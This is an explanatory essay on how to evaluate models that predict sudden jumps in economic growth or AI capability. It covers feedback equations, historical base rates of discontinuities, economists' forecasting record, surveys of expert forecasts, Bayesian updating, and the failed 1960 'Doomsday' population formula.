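# How to judge models that predict a sudden jump in economic growth or AI capability

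## Forecasts of sudden growth and the models behind them

Economies and technologies mostly change in small steps. The economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that US economic growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. Some models predict a sudden break from this pattern. In one group, world output starts to grow by 30 percent a year or more. In another, AI systems go from about human ability to far above it within years or months, which writers on AI call takeoff. Either would be a discontinuity, meaning a change much larger or faster than the earlier trend implied. Researchers often express the size of a discontinuity as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same change. The usual mechanism in these models is feedback, in which AI systems help with research that produces better AI systems, which then help more.

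The best-known statement of the feedback argument is I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* quotes the passage along with Good's estimate that such a machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century.

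That date has passed, which counts against Good's timing but not against his claim that an explosion would follow once the machine existed. He wrote that it would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no model of how much better each machine would be than the last, how long each would take to build, or whether improvements would get harder to find as the easy ones ran out.

### Four kinds of sudden change

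People who predict that growth will "explode" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The most modest forecast is a one-off jump in level, in which output rises a great deal in a short time and then resumes growing at about its old rate. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives an example in which production needs many different tasks, the tasks substitute poorly for one another, and AI supplies almost unlimited input to 90 percent of them. The economy's other resources can then move into the remaining 10 percent. With a middling assumption about how poorly the tasks substitute, output rises to 100 times its original level. Spread evenly over ten years, that is growth of about 58 percent a year; over twenty years, it is about 26 percent. Midway through the ten-year rise, the statistics would look like permanent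 explosive growth. A forecaster who extended the trend for another decade would predict a further hundredfold rise, but in the model growth would have returned to about its old rate. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than their others, partly because it depends so heavily on AI input being almost unlimited. If AI added only nine times the existing input on each task, output could not rise more than tenfold, even under full automation.

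A jump can also be a lasting rise in the growth rate. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, which Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, describe as having permanently raised global growth from near zero to over 2 percent a year. In a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, summarised by Erdil and Besiroglu, machine intelligence raises growth from 4.3 percent a year to roughly 40 percent. Growth is still exponential, because the new rate is steady, but output doubles about every two years instead of every sixteen or so.

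In superexponential growth, the percentage growth rate keeps rising. The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how automating the production of goods could cause this. If machines do every task, output is the stock of machines multiplied by their productivity. The growth rate then depends on the level of productivity, so it keeps rising as long as productivity improves. They call this a "Type I" growth explosion, in which the growth rate and output are both finite at every date.

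A finite-time singularity, or "Type II" explosion, is a date at which a model's output goes to infinity. Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example in 1985, which Ord (2026) retells in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. In it, AIs take over the work of making computers faster, and they run on those same computers. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point speed has doubled infinitely many times in the model.

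Rising growth rates do not necessarily lead to a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, the capability would multiply about 310-fold in the first year, but it would never reach infinity.

### The equation behind most of these models

Many models of feedback reduce to one line:

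$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology or AI capability, $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises, $k$ is a constant that sets the pace, and $r$ is the growth exponent. In a mechanistic model, $r$ follows from how research works instead of being picked by the modeler.

The exponent $r$ is what economists call an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Here the output is the speed of progress and the input is the level already reached. If $r$ is 0.5, a technology that is 1 percent more advanced improves about 0.5 percent faster.

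When $r$ is below 1, progress does not keep pace with the level, so the percentage growth rate falls as $A$ rises. (At $r = 0$ growth is a straight line, and below zero it is slower than that.) When $r$ is exactly 1, speed and level rise in proportion, and the result is ordinary exponential growth. When $r$ is above 1, each gain speeds up progress by more than its own percentage, growth is superexponential, and $A$ runs to infinity at a date

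$$t^* = \frac{1}{(r-1)\,k\,A_0^{\,r-1}}$$

where $A_0$ is the starting level. The figures below come from solving the equation for three technologies that all start at level 1 and all start out growing at 10 percent a year.

| Year | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
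| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

After five years the three technologies are within about 14 percent of one another. An observer with noisy data could hardly tell them apart, even though one is fizzling out and another is fifteen years from a singularity.

The column for $r = 0.5$ also shows most plainly that Good's premises can all be true without an explosion. Better technology helps to produce better technology there, and by year 20 the absolute pace of improvement has doubled, but the percentage growth rate has halved, from 10 to 5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good's word "unquestionably", because diminishing returns to research, or an input that the machines cannot supply, may keep the feedback loop too weak for an explosion.

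An exponent above 1 does not guarantee sudden growth either. At $r = 1.1$, with the same starting growth, the singularity is a hundred years away, and by year 20 the technology level has reached 9.3, compared with 7.4 for the plain exponential. A forecast of imminent takeoff needs an exponent well above 1 or fast initial growth.

All superexponential growth in this equation ends in a singularity because of the power law, not because of feedback in general. Other equations give superexponential growth that stays finite at every date, such as double-exponential growth.

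### What a singularity in a model means

People can use a model in which output becomes infinite without believing that this will happen. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects it to, and Trammell and Korinek note that basic physics rules it out. They add that physics also rules out endless exponential growth, though few people reject a 2 percent growth forecast for that reason.

The model must fail before it reaches the singularity at $t^*$, because some process that the equation leaves out, such as a shortage of energy or a limit on how good an algorithm can be, has to stop the growth it predicts. Physicists interpret singularities in their own models this way. A forecast's value depends on how much growth happens first. Suppose that the technology with $r = 1.5$ follows its curve until it has risen a hundredfold, in year 18, and then hits a ceiling. The model would be wrong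 only about the last two years before its singularity, and right about the hundredfold rise, which is the part people would want to know about in advance.

Predicting infinity is not enough to make a model absurd. A better objection names the limit that growth would reach and shows that it takes effect early. Anyone defending the model should also give some reason to think the equation holds over the range the forecast depends on.

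### Capability is not output

Good wrote about intelligence. Economists mostly write about output. A model may support a jump in one and not in the other.

Aghion and colleagues show how intelligence could explode without economic output doing the same. They split tasks into cognitive and physical ones. In their example, intelligence at cognitive tasks improves itself with an exponent above 1 and explodes. If production also requires physical tasks, the direct effect on output may be modest, because output is still limited by the physical tasks, which have not improved. Output explodes only if the new intelligence can also speed up invention in the physical tasks, which is a separate assumption. They caution that machine calculation has become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. Jones similarly notes that people have 100 million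 times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

The split can come even earlier. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that people pay for across the economy. AI progress might accelerate in the narrow skills, where a computer can easily check the answer, but remain slow in the broad ones. The feedback loop would then be real, and visible inside AI companies, but would barely show up in national accounts.

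Output can also take off without an intelligence explosion. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically, since machines could then build more machines, but that the effects of automating research alone are less certain. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the effect of automating production with technology held constant. In their model, if an AI system that does one worker's job costs 15,000 dollars and the economy saves at least a fifth of its income, output grows by more than 30 percent a year. They derive that cost from an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs. If that estimate were ten times as high, explosive growth would look unlikely at the hardware prices they used.

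AI capability has no agreed unit, but two measures recur in the debate. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate, often 50 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for a model's capability. Cunningham and colleagues describe both measures as common and flawed.

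Ord objects that the time horizon behaves rather like an engineer's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity when a system stops making mistakes. A system with an infinite time horizon would therefore be perfectly reliable on the kinds of computer task in METR's test set, but it could still be worse than a person at learning on the job or having original ideas.

Another problem with any single score is that whether capability is growing superexponentially can depend on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim of a singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm.

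### The checks

A reader can ask the following questions about a model of sudden change, roughly in this order. They also apply to a model of smooth growth, because $r = 1$ is as much an assumption as $r = 1.5$.

1. Which of the four changes does the model predict, and is it a change in capability or in output?
2. How often have changes of that size happened before, and what starting odds follow?
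3. Is the model a fitted curve, meaning a formula chosen because it matches past data, or a mechanistic model, which derives the path of growth from stated causes?
4. If it is a fitted curve, how well would it have forecast later data from earlier data?
5. If it has a feedback loop, how strong must the loop be before growth accelerates?
6. Does the jump follow from the stated causes, or did the modeller build it into the equations?
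7. Has anyone measured the parameters that decide the result?
8. Which scarce inputs or physical limits would stop the acceleration, and how early?
9. What else does the model predict, and has it happened?

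## Why economists distrust forecasts of sharp change, and what starting odds follow

Evidence for any model has to shift the odds a reader starts with. Most economists start with low odds on a sharp rise in growth, mainly because of the history of income in the United States.

### A century and a half of steady growth

Economists use the US to represent the frontier, the richest countries of a given period, which cannot grow by copying technology from richer ones. Jones reports in *The Facts of Economic Growth* that US income per person rose from about 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold increase at around 2 percent a year.

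Jones (1995) imagines an economist in 1929 who draws a straight line through the logarithm of US income per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast misses by only about 5 percent of GDP, or roughly two and a half years of growth, although the economist knows nothing of the coming Depression, the Second World War or the computer. Someone in 1929 who understood how thoroughly electric motors would change factories could have made a good case for faster growth, but the long-run growth rate barely changed.

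Growth might have slowed without electricity and computers, in which case each helped keep it at 2 percent, and AI may be the next technology to do so. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones expects AI capability to keep rising very fast but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones writes that it is "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

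The US growth record is also a little less regular than it looks. Economists usually plot it on a logarithmic scale, which makes changes in the growth rate hard to see. The blog Nintil gives the example of population, whose growth rate can halve while the line on such a plot still looks almost straight. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, adds that the trend is less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. Even so, the US record is good evidence against any model in which an important new technology is enough to raise growth severalfold. It is much weaker evidence about machines that could replace human researchers, because no economy has had them.

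### Diminishing returns

Steady growth has required a steeply rising research effort, because good ideas get harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the fish near the surface are caught first and each later catch takes longer. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) collects figures from several fields. The number of drugs approved by US regulators per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

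The number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. This exponential improvement continued despite diminishing returns to research. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and chipmakers kept up the pace only by using far more labour and capital.

Even with diminishing returns, growth can speed up or slow down, depending on whether research effort rises faster than ideas get harder to find. Someone who forecasts takeoff is claiming that AI systems will add to research effort fast enough. Someone who forecasts another century of 2 percent growth also needs research effort to keep rising. Davidson points out that this is doubtful, because the United Nations expects population growth to slow sharply, which will probably slow growth in the number of researchers. In the growth models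 he finds most plausible, income per person then grows more slowly too. He also finds it surprisingly hard to build a theory in which growth stays exponential, because in most of the models he reviews, one parameter must have exactly the right value, and a small change sends growth towards zero or infinity.

### Growth has accelerated before

Over a longer period, however, growth has accelerated. In the estimates of gross world product that Davidson uses, annual growth first passed 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in about 1400, and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took over six thousand years and the second took about five hundred. An economist in 1400 could have dismissed 3 percent growth as far outside anything on record, the same reason many people now give for dismissing 30 percent.

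The early figures are highly uncertain, and economic historians disagree about the shape of the growth curve. Some see growth accelerating smoothly over thousands of years, but most papers on very long-run growth describe a single shift to faster growth around the Industrial Revolution. Robin Hanson describes history as a sequence of distinct growth modes, in which the two most recent changes were to farming and then to industry.

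The starting odds depend heavily on the period chosen. If growth shifted up twice in the last 10,000 years, once with farming and once with industry, the chance of another shift before 2100 is about 1.5 percent. If the count starts in 1700 and includes only industry, one shift in about 325 years gives a chance of around 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is probably too high, since the period was chosen to begin just before the event it counts. The 1.5 percent figure may be too low, because far more people are inventing things now than in most of those 10,000 years.

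Davidson's "ignorance story" starts from economists' disagreement about why growth has risen so much over history. A person who distrusts all the theories has no good basis for saying that growth cannot rise again, and 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to provide one. Ruling out explosive growth, which Davidson defines as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, would require rejecting every theory that makes it plausible, and ignorance doesn't justify that.

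This works well against a forecaster who puts the chance at one in ten thousand, but it doesn't give a date or a number. It also supports some probability of stagnation, which Davidson considers highly plausible. For the near future he gives more weight to the recent record, because the data are better. His own estimate, a more than 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century, comes from a separate argument. He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30 percent, and the chance that explosive growth follows if it does at more than a third. Both judgements rest partly on models, so a reader who started from his 10 percent and then added the same models as evidence would count them twice.

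### Forecasters rarely see breaks coming

Economists also know how badly their profession has done at predicting much smaller breaks. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with what happened between 1992 and 2014. They counted any year in which output fell as a recession and found 153 of them, about 12 percent of all the country-years in the data. For each country they used the average of private forecasts. These are the forecasts from April of the year before:

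| Forecast made the April before | Recession followed | No recession followed |
|---|---|---|
| Output will fall | 5 | 8 |
| Output will not fall | 148 | 1,145 |

The forecasters predicted 5 of the 153 recessions in advance. Their forecasts improved during the recession year, but in October they were still predicting growth in 35 cases. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost identical. VoxEU, an economics site, reports that late in the previous year, forecasters had predicted none of the 62 recessions of 2008 and 2009. Morningstar's *Can Economists Help Investors Avoid Recessions?* reports that US forecasters have raised few false alarms but have usually called a recession only after it had begun.

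The table gives more reason to take predictions of a break seriously than to distrust them, although people often cite this record as grounds for distrust. When forecasters predicted a recession, they were right 5 times out of 13, or 38 percent of the time, which is over three times the 11.7 percent rate for all years. When they predicted growth, a recession still followed 11.4 percent of the time, so those forecasts gave almost no extra reason to feel safe. They were mostly correct, but only because recessions are uncommon.

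The same forecasters missed booms. An and colleagues defined a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average, and even in December of such years the forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. The researchers suggest that some forecasters rely on economic models that cannot produce large departures from normal levels. Incentives may also matter, since a forecaster can lose more by being wrong alone than they gain by being right. Either explanation would also lead economists to underrate a coming acceleration. So if economists mostly predict that growth will continue as before, their agreement is weak evidence that it will.

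### Simple rules are hard to beat

Economists also distrust forecasts of sharp change because complicated forecasting methods often do no better than simple ones. Since 1982 the statistician Spyros Makridakis and his collaborators have run competitions in which entrants forecast the withheld final part of many real data series. The first used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Simple methods such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past values that gives the most weight to recent ones, did about as well as far more elaborate statistical methods.

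Complex methods did better in later competitions. A hybrid of exponential smoothing and a neural network won the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series. Machine-learning methods took the top places in the fifth, on retail sales. Complexity helped when entrants had a lot of data to learn from. World economic history is a single series with very few changes in growth rate, which is closer to the conditions in which complex methods tend to disappoint.

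The forecasting competitions provide little direct evidence about takeoff. Their forecasts looked from hours or days to a few years ahead, and a rule that extends recent values will always miss a break that has not begun. But the competitions do justify requiring anyone who builds an elaborate growth model to compare it with a simple trend on past data before asking others to prefer it.

### How often technologies jump

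AI capability might jump without much effect on output, so individual technologies are a closer comparison for it than whole economies. The research group AI Impacts searched history for technologies that suddenly leapt ahead of their trend. The researchers gathered around ninety suggestions, many from questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). They chose measures such as ship size or explosive power and expressed each jump as the number of years of progress it would have taken at the earlier rate.

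AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* reports results for 38 trends. In 20 of them, at least one advance equalled ten or more years of earlier progress. In 15, at least one equalled a hundred years or more, which the researchers call a large discontinuity. They found 39 large discontinuities, but some depended on sparse data or a doubtful trend line, so they also identified "robust" ones, where the measure had clearly departed from its past course. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counts ten events that caused large, robust discontinuities. These include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which cut the time to send a message across the ocean from days to minutes or hours, and the first nuclear weapons, which released far more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive.

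About 32 percent of the trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. That figure is likely too high to use as a starting probability for AI, because the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a discontinuity. AI Impacts (2015) therefore describes it as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. A separate, quicker count, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, put 12 of 50 technologies in its "big" category. Its author guessed that a third of those might hold up under closer study, which would leave 4 in 50, or 8 percent.

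Both percentages cover the whole recorded history of a technology, while a forecast of takeoff usually covers the next few years or decades. If each trend covered 100 years and jumps were equally likely at any time, a 32 percent chance over the century would be about 3.8 percent per decade, and an 8 percent chance would be about 0.8 percent. If the trends covered 200 years on average, both figures would roughly halve. The assumption of constant odds is crude, but these counts reasonably support starting odds of a few percent per decade or less.

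AI Impacts likewise considers the default chance of a large jump "quite low" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, which is about AI that matches people across most tasks. It found the arguments for treating AI as an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so.

These odds apply to a single abrupt advance in a technical measure, not to a feedback loop that speeds up over several years, in which no single step need be far above the trend. They also don't apply to jumps in economic growth. The first nuclear weapons were among the largest jumps in the study, yet US income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year.

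### What forecasters expect from AI

In an older survey that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. But the organisers had shown them only twentieth-century growth data and not asked about advanced AI. The experts' answers may show what they think when nobody has raised the possibility of advanced AI.

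In a newer survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described the AI systems in detail and then asked about growth. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

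Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI capability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers finish in months or days what used to take years. An ability counted only if the AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The economists gave the slow scenario 38.6 percent, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent.

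These are the median forecasts of annual US growth, first with everything considered and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario happens:

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

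Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* gives the economists' median forecast for the slow scenario as 2 percent. Their forecast for the moderate scenario is between their overall forecast and their forecast for the rapid scenario.

In the table's rapid columns, the median economist in the survey expects growth of 3.5 percent a year, slower than the average for 1951 to 1973, even when assuming something close to the technology that leads to growth above 30 percent in Erdil and Besiroglu's analysis. Karger and colleagues find that their experts' disagreement about long-run outcomes is mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it will arrive.

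The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technology spreads slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which each took decades to affect productivity measurably. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. The arguments about slow adoption are plausible for the 2020s but less persuasive for the late 2040s, when AI of the rapid kind would have existed for at least fifteen years and could help firms adopt it.

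The spread around the medians was also wide. For the rapid scenario in the late 2040s, the typical range between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1 to 7 percent for economists and 2.3 to 9.3 percent for AI experts. Some respondents gave forecasts far outside these ranges. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49 percent chance and predicted growth of 32 percent a year between 2030 and 2050.

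The survey deserves some weight, because the respondents considered the relevant technology for hours and the superforecasters have a good record on other questions. But only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted finished it, and no superforecaster's record covers events decades away. The respondents could also win prizes for good explanations but not for accuracy, whereas interest rates reflect the growth expectations of people who lose money if they are wrong. Most importantly, many of the economists said that they had relied on historical growth rates. A reader who has already lowered the odds of a sudden jump because of 150 years of steady growth shouldn't lower them again by the same amount because of the survey, which partly reflects the same evidence.

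### How much evidence a forecast of takeoff needs

Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion need much stronger evidence than they have given. He calls their claim the singularity hypothesis, which holds that self-improving AI agents will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Thorstad discusses, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before month 18, and reaches infinity in that month. Thorstad calls such claims extraordinary, meaning that they have a low prior probability. He thinks defenders must do more than show that this kind of growth is physically possible or that a few considerations suggest it. Until they do, he argues, people should give the hypothesis low credence.

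Thorstad's sharpest criticisms concern arguments that would sound convincing whether or not an intelligence explosion was coming. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a modest gain in the ability to design intelligent systems leads to a large gain in the systems designed. His example was Alan Turing, who was perhaps somewhat better at design than the average person and produced the computer. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it cannot show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He also doubts that the gap between Turing and an average designer was small.

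Bostrom offers a longer list of scenarios. In one, the first human-level AI is a computer emulation of a human brain, and engineers soon find ways to simplify it and make it faster. Thorstad accepts that this could happen, since most new technologies improve quickly at first. But he sees no reason in the scenario to expect the improvements to continue until the emulation is vastly more intelligent than people.

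Some of his other evidence is weaker. He argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, such as in chess ratings, so exponential growth in intelligence would need even faster growth in computing. But chess ratings are logarithmic, as Ord's example showed, so he needs a reason to prefer them to a scale on which the same gains are exponential.

A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a digest of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, questioned whether the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim. If world output has accelerated for thousands of years, the commenter argued, a forecast that it will do so again extends one of the more robust patterns in history. The commenter conceded that faster economic growth doesn't imply an intelligence explosion, but thought a very large rise in machine intelligence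 would be unsurprising in a world with such growth. This disagreement is again about reference periods, because Thorstad's low prior depends on comparing takeoff with ordinary technologies and recent growth. A reader who gives weight to the longer record will start with a higher prior, though the uncertain early data and the last 150 years limit how much higher.

The same commenter argued that diminishing returns are compatible with acceleration. If AI makes it easy enough to add research effort, effort can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas. Machines might then do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, which for practical purposes could matter as much as one machine of godlike intelligence. This seems right as a reply to anyone who treats diminishing returns as decisive, but it shows only that a coherent model exists. We need measurements to tell whether that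 model describes real AI research.

Another commenter asked why growth must continue for long, since humans might lose control after a few days of explosive improvement. A reply compared a short burst to population growth after 1800, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. The two sides are partly discussing different claims. A brief jump past human ability needs less evidence than a thousandfold rise in intelligence, and a critic can refute the thousandfold rise without ruling out the brief jump.

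### Updating from the starting odds

Bayes' rule states how far a piece of evidence should move someone. It multiplies the odds they started with by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

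Suppose a reader gives a forecast of takeoff a 2 percent chance, which is within the range estimated from the historical counts. The odds are 2 to 98. The reader then hears a plausible story about how takeoff would happen. If takeoff is coming, someone could certainly tell such a story. If it isn't, an intelligent writer could probably still tell one, say with 80 percent probability. The likelihood ratio is 1 divided by 0.8, or 1.25, which raises the odds to 2.5 to 98 and the probability from 2 percent to about 2.5 percent.

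Now suppose researchers measure something the takeoff model depends on, such as how much faster AI research goes when AI systems do more of it. They get a result that had a 60 percent chance if the model is right and 3 percent if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 20, so the odds become 40 to 98 and the probability rises to about 29 percent.

| Starting probability | After the story (ratio 1.25) | After the measurement (ratio 20) |
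|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | 69% |

Forecasters predicted 5 of 153 recessions, or 3.3 percent, and raised false alarms in 8 of 1,153 other years, or 0.7 percent, so a prediction of recession had a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. By comparison, a ratio of 20 would be high for one measurement in economics, especially if the people who made it could have chosen among several ways of analysing the data.

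It would take 14 independent stories, each with a ratio of 1.25, to shift the odds as much as the one measurement. Most stories about takeoff are not independent. If five writers each describe AI systems that improve their own code, and all five assume that improvements won't get much harder to find, the fifth story adds almost no evidence beyond the first.

The calculation applies equally to someone who forecasts smooth growth. A clever person could also explain why AI will spread slowly, like electricity, whether or not that was true. Growth is not accelerating in today's figures, but this is only weak evidence against a model in which AI affects output only after it has automated most work. It is stronger evidence against a model that predicts growth should already be faster, and Davidson takes it as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will come within about twenty years.

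## Deciding whether a model fits a curve or explains a cause

A fitted curve and a mechanistic model can produce the same graph, so a close match to past growth doesn't show whether a model explains what caused it. One test that works for almost any model is to pick a cause of growth, change it, and see whether the forecast changes. The forecast will change if the model is mechanistic, but it can't if the model is a fitted curve, because the formula doesn't include the cause.

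World population is a good test case. Two published models produce nearly the same curve for it, one by fitting the data and the other by modeling the causes of growth, and the actual population has since diverged from that curve.

### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s and fitted this hyperbola to them:

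$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of people and $t$ is the year. The value 2026.87 is 13 November 2026, when the denominator reaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The formula matched the estimates with a typical error of about 7 percent. It corresponds to an exponent $r$ of about 2 in the growth equation $dA/dt = kA^r$, so the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people.

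The fit also looked stable. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about ten years.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1970 | 3.28 | 3.68 |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 |
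| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.02 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 |

The actual figures for 1960 and 1970 come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, and the later ones from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024). The formula's result was 8 percent too low for 1960 and more than three times the actual population for 2020. For early October 2026, five weeks before the date when it predicts an infinite population, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, while Statistics Times' *World Demographics* (2026) puts the actual number for the year at 8.3 billion.

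The failure took a long time to show. Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.09 percent a year in the late 1960s and then fallen, according to Worldometer's *World Population*. The formula required it to keep rising, to about 14 percent by 2020, when the actual rate was just under 1 percent. So the total stayed close to the curve for roughly 25 years after the process behind it had changed.

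Von Foerster and colleagues did offer a reason for the curve's shape. Most animals compete more as their numbers grow, which slows their growth. People can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature and might grow faster. This is a cause, but the formula has no variable for it, so nobody can use the formula to work out what would happen if people communicated twice as well. The engineers also argued that cutting families to just over two children would hold the population steady, but growth in their fitted equation depends only on how many people there are. The equation therefore can't account for couples having fewer children for reasons unrelated to population size.

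### Kremer's two causes

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Kremer derived nearly the same curve from an argument about ideas and food. He assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. An invention takes no more work to make if a million people use it than if ten do, so twice as many people should improve everyone's technology twice as fast. Technology $A$ therefore grows at the rate $gp$, where $p$ is population and $g$ is research productivity per person.

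The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When people have more than they need to get by, their numbers grow until the land is crowded enough to bring incomes back down. Better technology then leads to more people, and not to richer ones. With the amount of land fixed at 1, total output is

$$Y = A\,p^{\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less than the last. Output per person is $A\,p^{\alpha-1}$, and if population always adjusts to hold that at a constant level, $p$ must grow $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as $A$. Kremer puts $1-\alpha$, the share of output that goes to land, at about a third. Technology that is 1 percent better therefore supports about 3 percent more people. Putting the two assumptions together gives

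$$\frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The percentage growth rate of population is proportional to population, as in the hyperbola. In 37 periods going back a million years, Kremer found that annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each extra billion people. Von Foerster's formula implies almost exactly the same number. Some of the early data are poor. Hanson (2000) notes that Edward Deevey gave no sources for the oldest population estimates, which were never peer reviewed. But Kremer got nearly the same slope when he used only the data after 200 BC.

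This agreement doesn't favour Kremer's explanation over the bare formula, because both fit much the same record. Evidence for his causes has to come from elsewhere, and some of it concerns the Malthusian step. Ashraf and Galor compared countries between the years 1 and 1500 and found that better technology significantly raised population density but had no significant effect on living standards.

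Kremer also considered a rival explanation in which technology speeds up by itself and population follows. This explanation can produce the same historical curve only if technology's own growth exponent is about 4. In that case, the doubling of technology since the Second World War should have made technology grow eight times as fast, and nothing like that happened.

### Regions cut off by the sea

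Kremer's best evidence comes from places where the supposed cause, population, differed. At the end of the last Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small, nearby Flinders Island then had almost no contact until about 1500. If they began with similar technology and population density, the larger regions had more people and, in his model, should have advanced faster. If technology improves regardless of population, land area should make no difference.

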